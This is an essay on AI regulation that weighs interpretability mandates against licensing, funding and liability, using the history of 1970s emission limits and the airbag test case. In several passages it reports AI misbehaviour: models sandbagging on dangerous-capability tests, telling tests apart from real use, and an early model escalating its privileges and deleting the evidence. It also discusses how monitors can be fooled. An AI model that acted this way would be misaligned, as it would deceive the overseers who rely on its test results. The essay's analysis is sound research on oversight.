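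1. **Domain coverage:** most of what people actually do with the system falls within the authorized use.
2. **Verifier strength:** someone can check its outputs, for example with a mathematical proof, a clinical trial or an institutional review.
3. **Monitoring:** someone would notice if it performed worse after release.
4. **Accountability:** a named person or organization is responsible for it.
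5. **Contestability:** people affected by its decisions can get reasons and appeal.
6. **Revocation:** someone has decided in advance what would lead to its withdrawal, and who would act.

The system scores 1 for each of the six conditions it meets and 0 for each it fails, and its overall result is the lowest score. A hospital tool that met five conditions would average about 0.83, but its overall result would be 0, so the regulator would withhold authorization. Strong evidence about a model's internals could not make up for a missing appeals process.

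This is a strict standard. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found plans for a prospective study after release for only 62 of them. The other 630 would fail the monitoring condition. Konrad and colleagues also rate the present rules for AI in medicine, credit, hiring, autonomous vehicles and infrastructure, and criminal justice, and give each area a low mark on at least one condition.

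The six conditions could also halt a lot of AI. But a medical device maker knows how to run a follow-up study and could pay for one, whereas no developer can currently buy a full explanation of a frontier model.

### The 53-point gap

Konrad and colleagues also argue that understanding a model may not help anyone fix it. They cite a gap of 53 percentage points in a medical setting, but they describe it in two ways. When discussing the evidence, they describe a gap between the information about hazards that researchers could detect inside the model and the model's outward behavior, while their summary describes one between the model's internal representations and "output correction".

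Measuring how often a model fails to act on information it has does not show whether researchers can correct it. Suppose a model is given the notes of 100 patients in danger. Researchers find signs of danger in its internal activity for 90 of them, but its answers include warnings for only 40. The 50-point gap measures that failure. To learn whether they can correct the model, researchers would have to change its internal activity and count how many more warnings it then gives.

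The 53-point figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability*, a 2026 study by Basu and colleagues. According to its subtitle, mechanistic methods cannot correct a language model's errors "despite near-perfect internal representations", so the study makes a claim about correction as well as detection. The description in the discussion fits the figure better because it compares what the model represents internally with what it does. Either way, the figure comes from a single medical setting and can't establish how useful interpretability is for frontier models in general.

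The example also partly supports an interpretability requirement. If researchers can detect a danger that the model's answers leave out, the hospital can send the case to a doctor without correcting the model. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model would also want to know that its answers omit hazards it has the information to report. Konrad and colleagues cite another result, in which prompts and further training changed models' behavior better than sparse autoencoders did, but a method that is poor at changing a model can still be good at finding out what is wrong with it.

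### How far the surgeon comparison goes

The surgeon comparison depends on a track record. An examiner can predict how a newly qualified surgeon will perform because generations of surgeons have taken similar exams and a surgeon changes little from year to year. Developers replace AI models often, and a new model may fail in ways its predecessor didn't.

A popular model can build a record quickly, since it may answer more questions in a day than a surgeon treats patients in a lifetime. Monitoring would soon reveal its common mistakes, but rare failures are a greater problem. A medical board can revoke a surgeon's license after a few patients are harmed, but revocation is of little use if a model's first serious failure is a catastrophe.

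The comparison also assumes that performance in a test predicts performance at work. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite evidence against this for AI. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. It scored 0.83, meaning that, given one of each, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Another study found that researchers could prompt or train models to deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

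A surgeon may also be more careful when an examiner is watching, but surgical exams test for skill, and an incompetent surgeon can't fake a difficult operation. Many AI safety tests check that a model lacks something, such as an ability to make weapons or a tendency to deceive, and a model can fake that lack by holding back.

Konrad and colleagues would respond by using several kinds of independent evaluator and publishing where the evaluators disagree. This would help if the evaluators' methods had different weaknesses, but much less if the model could recognize all their tests, because the evaluators might then agree on the wrong answer.

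Konrad and colleagues also concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that such evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Supporters of an interpretability requirement can agree that it shouldn't be the only condition. They need only show that it is necessary for frontier models, which they could do under this principle by showing that no other signal is reliable.

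The six conditions might even lead to the same result. If a model could fool every outside check, it should get a 0 for verifier strength, and the regulator would withhold authorization until someone invented a better check. The rule would then be technology-forcing, and interpretability researchers would be obvious candidates to invent that check.

Licensing by use has another gap for frontier models. Konrad and colleagues place the duties on whoever deploys a model in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank. But a person who asks a public chatbot for help with a biological weapon won't apply for authorization. The developer creates that risk by releasing the model to everyone, so someone has to decide whether the general release is safe. For a tool that reads X-rays in one hospital, though, the six conditions seem a better safeguard than requiring an explanation of the whole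 model.

### Who pays, and who bears the risk

The alternatives to a mandate differ in who pays for the research and in what happens if it fails.

| Policy | Who pays for the research | Who loses money if it fails | What happens if no method arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Developers, if they choose to | Developers that tried | Releases continue, and the public may learn how little developers understand |
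| **Public grants** | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Releases continue |
| **Prizes and purchase commitments** | Investors, whom taxpayers repay if they succeed | Investors | Releases continue, and taxpayers owe nothing |
| **Liability** | Developers, if they fear lawsuits | Developers that tried | Releases continue, and some victims win damages |
| **Interpretability requirement** | Developers | Developers, including through lost sales | New frontier models stay off the market until legislators change the law |

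**Disclosure** costs the least, but the company decides what to report. Ball quotes Amodei as admitting that, even with reports of hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei offered this as a reason for embedded evaluators. They could tell the public what a company had left out, but they could not explain how a model works if nobody understood it.

With a grant, taxpayers bear the risk that the research fails, while with a prize, investors do. Suppose a research program costs $200 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing a usable method. A grant would cost taxpayers $200 million whether or not the program succeeded. Investors would need a prize of at least $1 billion to break even on average. Taxpayers would pay a $1 billion prize only if the program succeeded, so its average cost to them would also be $200 million. A large company could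 afford to risk $200 million, but a university laboratory probably couldn't.

Like a prize, a purchase commitment pays only for success, but the winner has to supply something buyers can use. This may suit interpretability better than a single prize, because a government agency that has to inspect new models every few months has little use for a method that works once in a laboratory.

**Liability** gives developers a reason to avoid harm without telling them how. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should pay for harms they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. Both men think liability is necessary but not enough. It is especially weak at forcing new technology, because a court would find it hard to call a developer careless for not using a method that nobody had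 invented. It could do more if a developer ignored a method that already existed.

An interpretability requirement costs the government little beyond enforcement, but everyone else can lose much more. Developers lose sales, people who would have used the new models lose their benefits, and these losses grow every year that nobody finds a method that meets the requirement. A prize costs taxpayers nothing during that time, but the public remains exposed to models that nobody understands.

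The choice therefore depends partly on which failure would be worse. Someone who thinks the next few generations of models will be mostly safe and very useful should prefer grants and prizes, since a failed research program would do relatively little harm. Someone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe has more reason to accept the drawbacks of a mandate. Lifland wants a long slowdown but would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block dangerous models until safety improves. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone inventing a way to measure understanding.

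Governments can also combine these policies. Grants would make a mandate less likely to turn into a permanent ban. A legislature could start with a purchase commitment and use the product's specification as a draft of the later legal test. If a company met the specification without really understanding its model, the government would lose some money, but it could correct the test before using it to decide which models to allow.

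## Did the 1970 emission limits produce the technology that met them?

When Congress passed limits on car exhaust in December 1970, no carmaker could meet them. By 1981, almost all new cars had to meet two of the three limits, but those two took effect five or six years late, and Congress loosened the third. Carmakers had also been testing the basic device since the 1950s. Supporters of technology-forcing regulation often cite this case. The more the law contributed to the technology, the more the case supports an interpretability requirement.

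### Three limits and an escape hatch

The Act covered three pollutants. Hydrocarbons are mostly unburned fuel, and they help form smog. Carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns with too little oxygen. Nitrogen oxides form when engine heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine, so an engine that burns fuel hotter and more completely tends to produce more of them.

Congress required a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year and a 90 percent cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. The limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car with no controls emitted about 8.7, 87 and 3.5 grams per mile, respectively, according to the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). New cars had to stay within the limits for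 50,000 miles.

Lee Iacocca of Ford warned Congress that, with the technology of the day, the company could not keep making cars under these cuts after January 1, 1975, according to the legal scholar Ann Carlson in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

Congress allowed for failure by letting the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year, on four conditions. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest, and the companies had to have made every good-faith effort to meet the limits. The companies also had to show that the technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated that it was.

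### A device that carmakers already knew

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. In an oxidation catalyst for cars, a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal covers ceramic pellets or a ceramic honeycomb inside the exhaust system. As hot exhaust flows over the metal, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. For carbon monoxide, the reaction is 2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂.

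The inventor Eugene Houdry had built a basic catalytic converter for cars by the late 1950s. In 1957, researchers working for the carmakers' joint committee concluded that oxidation catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons. Dexter (1979) notes in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, that the researchers also warned readers not to expect the devices on cars soon. The converters were bulky, got very hot and were slow to warm up, and the lead in petrol ruined them. The researchers had not looked at nitrogen oxides.

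Three of the four devices that California certified in June 1964 were oxidation catalysts. Each came from a chemical company working with a parts manufacturer. The carmakers instead delayed the spark and mixed less fuel with more air, and all except Chrysler added an air pump. Chrysler's changes cost less than the outsiders' devices, and the other carmakers' changes cost about the same as those devices. These methods were enough while the limits were loose. In 1970 the federal government still allowed ten times as much hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide as the new limits would.

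The principle of the catalytic converter was old by the time Congress acted. But nobody had a catalyst that could meet the limits for 50,000 miles, a national supply of petrol that wouldn't ruin it, or factories that could make millions of them. Serious work on a system that would also remove nitrogen oxides had apparently not begun.

### The argument over what was possible

The government didn't know how close the carmakers were to meeting the limits, and the 1969 antitrust settlement kept them from sharing their research. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this left an information vacuum, which the EPA filled through assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975. The suspension clause helped because a company that wanted more time had to give the agency its test results.

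Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and International Harvester soon followed. At the hearings that April, the carmakers said nobody could yet mass-produce the technology. Engelhard, a precious-metals company developing a converter with Ford, contradicted them. It said its converter had stayed within the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, and later that year it announced that the converter had reached 50,000.

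Ford replied that Engelhard had used unusually pure petrol and oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975, and that it had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. Chrysler dropped Engelhard as a supplier. Engelhard's officials called this a punishment for speaking out, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic.

William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, refused the suspension in May 1972. He had data from 500 test cars. But as Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, pointed out when the carmakers appealed, only one of those cars had met both limits, and none had done so over 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus therefore had to predict how the cars would perform. His staff used a simple formula:

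emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict Ford's hydrocarbon emissions at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied emissions at 4,000 miles by 0.80, so it expected the exhaust to get cleaner as the car aged. The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5. For a car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, well within the limit of 0.41. The Academy's factor gives 0.75, nearly twice the limit.

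GM had done little testing with the most effective kind of catalyst. The EPA's staff calculated how clean a GM engine's untreated exhaust would become with an Engelhard catalyst that carmakers had tested mainly on Fords.

### Which mistake would cost more

In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. Writing for the majority, Judge Leventhal accepted that the EPA could rely on predictions. But the only real tests suggested that the technology was not available, so the agency had to show that its prediction method was reliable.

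He also compared the harm that two possible mistakes could do. An unnecessary suspension would do little harm to the air, because 1974 cars would already emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. If the EPA refused a suspension and the technology then failed, the damage could spread through an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. The court didn't believe that the government would shut the industry down.

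An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a refusal later by relaxing the limits. Leventhal replied that this would hurt the company that had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If Ford refitted its factories for the strict limits and GM then failed to meet them, the government would probably relax the limits to suit GM. Ford would then have cars that cost more and drove worse than GM's. A company that expected this would have a reason not to take the lead.

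The court declined to order a one-year delay and gave the EPA 60 days to reconsider, though Carlson writes that it ordered the delay. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but objected to the majority studying the EPA's statistics itself. He wrote that he didn't know enough about such matters to judge them, and that courts should instead make agencies expose their methods to challenge from other experts. Judges reviewing a test of how well a developer understands a model would have the same problem, and experts in that field agree on much less.

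### A trial run in California

Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the suspension on April 11, 1973. By then the technology had improved a great deal. Of the six latest GM test cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three were still within the 1975 limits and two more had almost met them. His staff replaced the old formula with a more cautious method designed for 95 percent confidence. They estimated that GM could meet the limits with at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford with 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester with 26 percent, and Chrysler with none.

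Manufacturing worried Ruckelshaus most. Carmakers would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and nobody had experience mass-producing them. He wrote that he might have dismissed a warning about this from the carmakers alone, but Walker Manufacturing, which made the metal containers for catalysts and stood to profit from a strict rule, gave the same warning.

He therefore set interim limits that he thought carmakers could generally meet without catalysts in most of the country. California's limits were strict enough to require a catalyst on every new passenger car. The state bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so each company would have to learn to make catalysts but would not have to risk its whole output. Carlson thinks California deserves more credit for the converter than it usually gets, because it kept up the pressure on carmakers when the national limits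 were relaxed.

The EPA also had to regulate the petrol industry, because lead would have ruined the catalysts. In December 1972 it issued a rule to make petrol with almost no lead generally available by July 1974.

Most carmakers then used more catalysts than Ruckelshaus had expected. According to Dexter, GM put them on all of its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75 percent, Ford on 70 percent and American Motors on a third. A catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so engineers could sacrifice less fuel economy to make the engine run clean. This mattered to GM, whose 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American carmaker's.

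The law had also given GM, the country's largest carmaker, a financial reason to defend it. One observer estimated in 1975 that GM had invested about $215 million in developing oxidation catalysts. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the limits at their 1974 level, GM testified that its converters were ready and that the fuel they saved would cover their $150 price.

### How the dates slipped

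The EPA and Congress continued to delay the limits. In July 1973 the EPA moved the nitrogen oxide limit from 1976 to 1977. The next year Congress extended the interim limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide through 1976 and moved the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978. Early in 1975 Russell Train, who now headed the EPA, granted another year because of concern that catalysts might emit dangerous amounts of sulfates. That danger never materialized. Congress set a new schedule in the 1977 amendments. The table gives the limits in grams per mile by model year.

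| Pollutant | Original limit | 1975 | 1976 | 1977–79 | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrocarbons** | 0.41 from 1975 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| **Carbon monoxide** | 3.4 from 1975 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| **Nitrogen oxides** | 0.4 from 1976 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Sources disagree about three of these figures. For carbon monoxide, Dexter gives 15 in 1980 and 7.0 in 1981, but the statute as published by GPO, the federal government's printer, sets 7.0 for 1980 and the full 90 percent cut from 1981. The statute also allowed waivers. EPA's *Revised motor vehicle exhaust emission standards for carbon monoxide* (1979) let certain models from six manufacturers emit up to 7.0 grams in 1981, and in most cases also in 1982, which may explain part of the disagreement. For nitrogen oxides in 1976, Dexter gives 2.0 in one place and 3.1 in another. The table uses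 3.1, which California's regulators listed that June as the current federal limit.

The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0, two and a half times the original 0.4. A later law phased in the 0.4 limit for new petrol cars between 1994 and 1996, 18 to 20 years after the original date.

### Meeting all three limits at once

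An oxidation catalyst makes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide harmless by adding oxygen, so it can't treat nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen. A three-way catalyst treats all three pollutants, using the metal rhodium as well as platinum. In one of its reactions, carbon monoxide takes the oxygen from nitric oxide, which removes both pollutants: 2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂.

This works only if the exhaust contains the right amount of oxygen. When the engine takes in too much air, the carbon monoxide reacts with the spare oxygen instead of with the nitrogen oxides. When it takes in too much fuel, there isn't enough oxygen to oxidize the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The catalyst removes all three pollutants well only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel.

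An ordinary carburetor, the part that mixed air and fuel in most cars of the time, could not hold the ratio that steady. Engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer, which added fuel when the sensor detected too much oxygen and cut it back when the sensor detected too little.

Universal Oil Products, a catalyst maker, proposed a three-way converter in 1973. Early in 1975, a GM vice president still called the technology "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976, California's regulators announced that a Volvo had met all three of the original limits. Four test cars averaged 0.20 grams per mile of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. They also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in other states.

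Critics objected that the sensor had to be replaced every 15,000 miles, that the system needed expensive fuel injection, and that it used more rhodium than mines could supply for the whole industry. The system had also worked only on a four-cylinder engine, while many American cars had six or eight cylinders. These were good reasons not to require it on every car in 1977. But Volvo put it on sale that model year, only one year after the law's original final deadline. The rest of the industry took several more years to adopt it.

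Volvo did little of the technical work itself. Engelhard made the catalyst, and the German company Bosch supplied the sensor, the electronic control and the fuel injection. But Volvo and its Swedish rival Saab had a strong motive. Rising wages and a rising currency were making their cars expensive in the United States, and they wanted to offer buyers something better for the higher price. Dexter also quotes a magazine's remark that a company of Volvo's size couldn't expect to influence Congress. GM and Ford had enough money to develop the system first but less reason to do so, and they introduced their own versions in California in the 1978 model year.

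### How much credit the law deserves

The timing is the strongest evidence that the law produced the technology. Carmakers had declined to use catalysts in 1964, but they put them on most new cars within five years of the 1970 Act. Dexter dates serious work on the three-way system to the early 1970s, when the new limits made a major innovation necessary. But he also credits the electronics it needed, which had become cheap and widely available. If Congress had passed the same law in 1960, carmakers might have had no affordable way to control the fuel mixture. Johnson notes that the work later went far beyond what the law required, as engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used computers to improve combustion in general.

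The law also affected which technologies succeeded. In December 1972, the EPA certified that a new Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst, and Ford and Chrysler both bought licenses to make it. Chrysler was also developing its own "lean-burn" engine, which used extra air to burn its fuel more completely. Both designs would have had trouble meeting a strict nitrogen oxide limit. Chrysler cut its plans for the lean-burn engine's first model year from 200,000 cars to 65,000, and some observers suspected regulation was the main reason. The Act let companies choose their method, but in practice its three limits together favored the three-way catalyst.

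Leventhal wrote in his opinion that Congress expected the Act to push carmakers to study new kinds of engines, but they worked mostly on converters for the old one. He doubted that even an extra year would give them enough time to develop anything else. A short deadline for interpretability might have a similar effect. Developers would probably add tools to today's networks, because designing a network that is easier to understand would take longer.

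### What patents can show

A history of one industry can't show what would have happened without the law. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, looked for more systematic evidence in patents, comparing emission controls with safety equipment because Congress began regulating both at about the same time and the same companies fought both sets of rules.

They searched US patents by keyword and by technical category, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. This left 2,108 emission-control patents and 6,357 safety patents, with application dates between 1968 and 1998. They then tested whether companies obtained more patents after regulation became more expensive to meet. Their model was roughly this:

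expected patents = exp(*a* + *b* × log(earlier compliance cost) + *c* × all car patents + year effect)

The equation uses compliance costs from one or two years earlier and includes the count of all car patents to account for general growth in patenting. The number *b* measures how strongly patents are associated with compliance costs. If *b* were 0.2, a 10 percent rise in compliance costs would be associated with about 2 percent more patents.

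For safety equipment, *b* was positive and statistically significant. The link was clear for airbags but not for seat belts. For emission controls, *b* was not significant in any version of the model.

Lee and colleagues think that a 30-year average hides the effect of the emission limits, because the government added no new limits for most of the 1980s. They rely instead on the year effects, which measure how far patenting in a given year differed from what the rest of the model predicts. The year effects rose after the 1970 Act and peaked in 1976 or 1977, then rose again before the tighter limits of 1994 and peaked in 1992 or 1993. One would expect this pattern if companies were preparing for limits a few years ahead. American companies also had unusually many emission patents from 1970 to 1974, even after adjusting for foreign companies' patents.

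But a year effect includes everything else that happened that year. The 1973 oil crisis and the spread of cheap electronics could also have led to more patents on engine controls. The study's results are consistent with the limits having encouraged invention, but its most direct test did not detect that link.

Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of innovation, because companies don't patent every invention and a minor improvement counts as much as a major one. A large number of patents doesn't mean a product will reach buyers. Safety equipment had three times as many patents as emission controls, yet carmakers did not make airbags standard until the late 1980s, about 15 years after the government's first deadline for them.

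### Where interpretability stands by comparison

One advantage the converter had over interpretability was a working prototype. By 1970 chemists had long known how to clean exhaust with a catalyst, and companies had to make the device durable and mass-produce it. A test rule could similarly require developers to do reliably, on a frontier model, what researchers can already do some of the time. A full-account rule would have no comparable prototype to build on, because researchers have come close to a complete explanation only for tiny networks. The nitrogen oxide limit suggests that lawmakers might later weaken such a rule. It was the furthest from anything carmakers had studied before the Act, and it was the one that Congress loosened.

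Regulators also had **a measurement that everyone accepted**, the grams of emissions from a car on a test stand. The companies and the EPA mostly argued about how to predict the result at 50,000 miles, and even that led to two rounds of hearings and a court case. There is no such unit for how well people understand a neural network, so the arguments would start much earlier, over how to measure it.

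The third advantage was **a stable target**. Petrol engines produced the same three pollutants in 1981 as in 1970, so early work on catalysts was still useful a decade later. AI developers release new models every few months, and a method that explains one model may not work on its successor.

Independent suppliers were also freer to speak out. Engelhard had no older car parts business to protect, but it still lost Chrysler as a customer after publicly contradicting the carmakers. An outside interpretability company would take a greater risk by saying that a strict standard was achievable, because it would depend on developers for access to their models.

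If someone invented an interpretability method that worked, other developers could probably adopt it much faster than carmakers adopted the catalyst. Ruckelshaus delayed the limits mainly because factories had to make ten million devices that nobody had mass-produced. An interpretability method is largely software, and every copy of a model is the same, so a developer would need to apply it only once per model.

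AI developers are also rivals with different incentives, as carmakers were in the 1970s. A smaller developer that couldn't match the leaders on performance might try to be the first to comply, much as Volvo did. It is harder to predict whether a large developer would come to defend the rule, as GM did. GM's catalysts saved its customers fuel, and interpretability would need to bring developers a comparable benefit, such as finding faults that customers complain about. If it only satisfied the regulator, a developer that could comply would have little reason to oppose a delay unless it expected its rivals to fail.

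## What would a developer have to show?

Carmakers and the EPA agreed to measure exhaust in grams per mile over a fixed driving cycle. An interpretability requirement would need a similarly agreed way to measure how well a developer understands a model. An American court considered, in a dispute over airbags, what happens when a government requires a new technology before there is a reliable test for it.

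### The airbag and the dummy

The case was *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in 1972. A federal safety agency had given carmakers until August 1975 to make new cars that protected everyone inside without relying on passengers to fasten anything, which in practice meant airbags. The agency measured protection with a test dummy. In a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a wall, for example, the dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the acceleration due to gravity, except for very brief peaks.

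The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the agency could require technology that didn't yet exist, as long as it didn't demand the impossible or drive a manufacturer out of business. The carmakers had argued that the 1966 safety law let the agency require only devices that were ready to install. The court replied that a House committee had rejected the industry's attempt to tie safety standards to its own pace of innovation.

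But the court struck down the test. The law required standards in "objective terms", and the majority set three conditions for an objective test:

1. It gives identical results when someone repeats it under exactly the same conditions.
2. It demonstrates compliance decisively through a rational procedure.
3. Its result comes from measuring instruments and not from anyone's opinion.

The dummy failed because its specifications allowed anything from a very stiff neck to a very flexible one, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies could both meet the specifications and give different results for the same car. Engineers had written the specifications for a research tool, and the agency called the dummy only the best available. The agency promised not to penalize a company whose car passed the company's own test but failed the agency's, if differences between the dummies explained the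 results. The court called this promise "illusory" because officials would still have to judge what had caused the different results.

The majority concluded that the government may require companies to invent a safety device, but may not require them to invent the test for it at the same time. It told the agency to write better specifications and to postpone the deadline until a reasonable time after that. An appeals court later wrote in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that the rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress".

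Judge William Miller dissented on the test. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that demanding a finished test for an unfinished device got the order backwards. He argued that companies could develop the airbag and help develop the dummy at the same time, and that they needed the full test specifications only a reasonable time before the deadline. He warned that under the majority's reading, the agency would be unable to push the industry where no test yet existed.

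The ruling interpreted one statute, so it wouldn't bind legislators who wrote an interpretability law in different words. They could adopt Miller's view and announce the requirement before publishing the test. But the majority's practical worry would remain, because a developer can't direct its research at a pass mark that depends on who does the measuring. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) finds that proposals to regulate AI commonly face this difficulty, because experts don't agree on the technical standards needed to implement them.

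### How much of the model an explanation reproduces

The easiest measure to compute is how well an explanation can stand in for the thing it explains. Researchers remove a part of the network, put their explanation of it in its place, and check how much of the model's performance survives:

share reproduced = (score with explanation − score with part removed) ÷ (original score − score with part removed)

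Suppose a model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, 30 percent when researchers remove the part being explained, and 75 percent when they replace that part with the explanation. The explanation recovers 45 of the 50 lost percentage points, or 90 percent.

This measure would satisfy the Sixth Circuit, because a computer can run it repeatedly and get the same number. A pass would mean that the explanation captures nearly everything the part contributes on the test material. But an exact copy of the part would score 100 percent and explain nothing, so the rule would have to limit how complicated an explanation may be, and there is no agreed limit. Because the score is an average, it also hides rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, an explanation that reproduced everything except the misbehavior would score 99.9999 percent.

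*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) provides evidence that this kind of score can rise while an explanation becomes less useful. The paper presents a tool that uses two AI models. One describes activations, the numbers a network computes while it works, in ordinary English. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals.

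In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such pairs on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and tested whether the descriptions would help an auditor. Every score rose sharply during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but two scores fell. One measured whether the descriptions revealed a plausible method for solving a math problem, and the other whether they revealed when someone had written a passage of prose. A description can earn a good reconstruction score by repeating the text the model has just read, which doesn't help an auditor who has also read it.

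The descriptions can also be wrong. A witness might describe a thief as a tall man with red hair who drove off in a blue car. The police could pick the right man out of a line-up even if the car was green. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) predicts a similar problem, because training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from another, even if some of its claims are false. In its experiment, a model given a true description picked the matching activation out of 40 in 95 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent by guessing. But the paper conjectures that these descriptions would not help a monitor tell a true account from a fluent one with a single false claim.

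Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having an AI judge reward statements it could verify and penalize those it could refute. They used the judge only briefly at the end of training, because descriptions became vague and full of hedges when they used it throughout.

Today, a developer could report a reconstruction score for parts of a frontier model. Explaining the whole model is much further away, since by 2025 Anthropic had found only a small share of a model's concepts.

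### Predicting what a change will do

Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding suggests a harder test. The developer studies its model and files predictions about what will happen if someone changes the model's internals. For instance, the developer might predict that the model will stop recognizing sarcasm if a certain component is switched off. An examiner then makes the changes and counts how many predictions come true.

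The examiner would need to compare the developer's score with a baseline. Suppose 85 of 100 randomly chosen changes have no visible effect. A developer that predicted "no effect" every time would score 85 percent without knowing anything, so a score of 90 percent would be only five points above that baseline.

A pass would be good evidence that the developer knows what causes the tested behavior. But an examiner can try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes, and switching parts off may put a network into states that never occur in normal use. No one appears to have published a score of this kind for a whole frontier model.

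Bazzani and Mossing tested part of the skill by adding the internal signals for 58 known concepts to a model's activations and checking whether the tools' descriptions named them. Tools that read many layers of the network did better than tools that read only one. An auditor would also have to say what the added concept does to the model's answers.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's response. An AI investigator looked for odd behavior in models' ordinary responses and worked out what triggered it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

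A second AI system then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. Using models from two other companies as the predictor didn't help, and neither did having an AI agent spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

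The tools' output usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior in question. But when an edit did change the behavior, the descriptions from natural language autoencoders contained an explicit causal claim linking the two in only 0.6 percent of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They excluded tools that alter a model because a predictor could have used them to approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result. The models they studied were also much smaller than frontier models. Still, their findings are discouraging for a law that defines understanding as the ability to predict behavior.

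A high score might not prove understanding either. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on thousands of these experiments, and the models became substantially better at predicting their own responses to edits. A developer could submit such predictions without any person learning why they were right.

### Covering a list of dangers

A regulator might care less about general understanding than about specific dangers. It could list those dangers and require a check of the model's internals for each, with stated rates of hits and false alarms. If a developer had adequate checks for 15 of 20 listed dangers, its coverage would be 75 percent.

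Full coverage would mean that every listed danger was monitored, but it would provide no information about dangers missing from the list. Measuring the hit rate also requires known examples. To find out how often a check detects a model that is secretly working against its developer, researchers need several models they know are doing so.

Anthropic already looks for particular dangers inside its models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a sparse autoencoder found internal features that researchers labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of that model devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers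 also found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the descriptions showed awareness of being tested in 26 percent of transcripts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. It also warns against reading the descriptions as a transcript of the model's thoughts. Some of their wording comes from another Claude model, which researchers asked at the start of training to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like.

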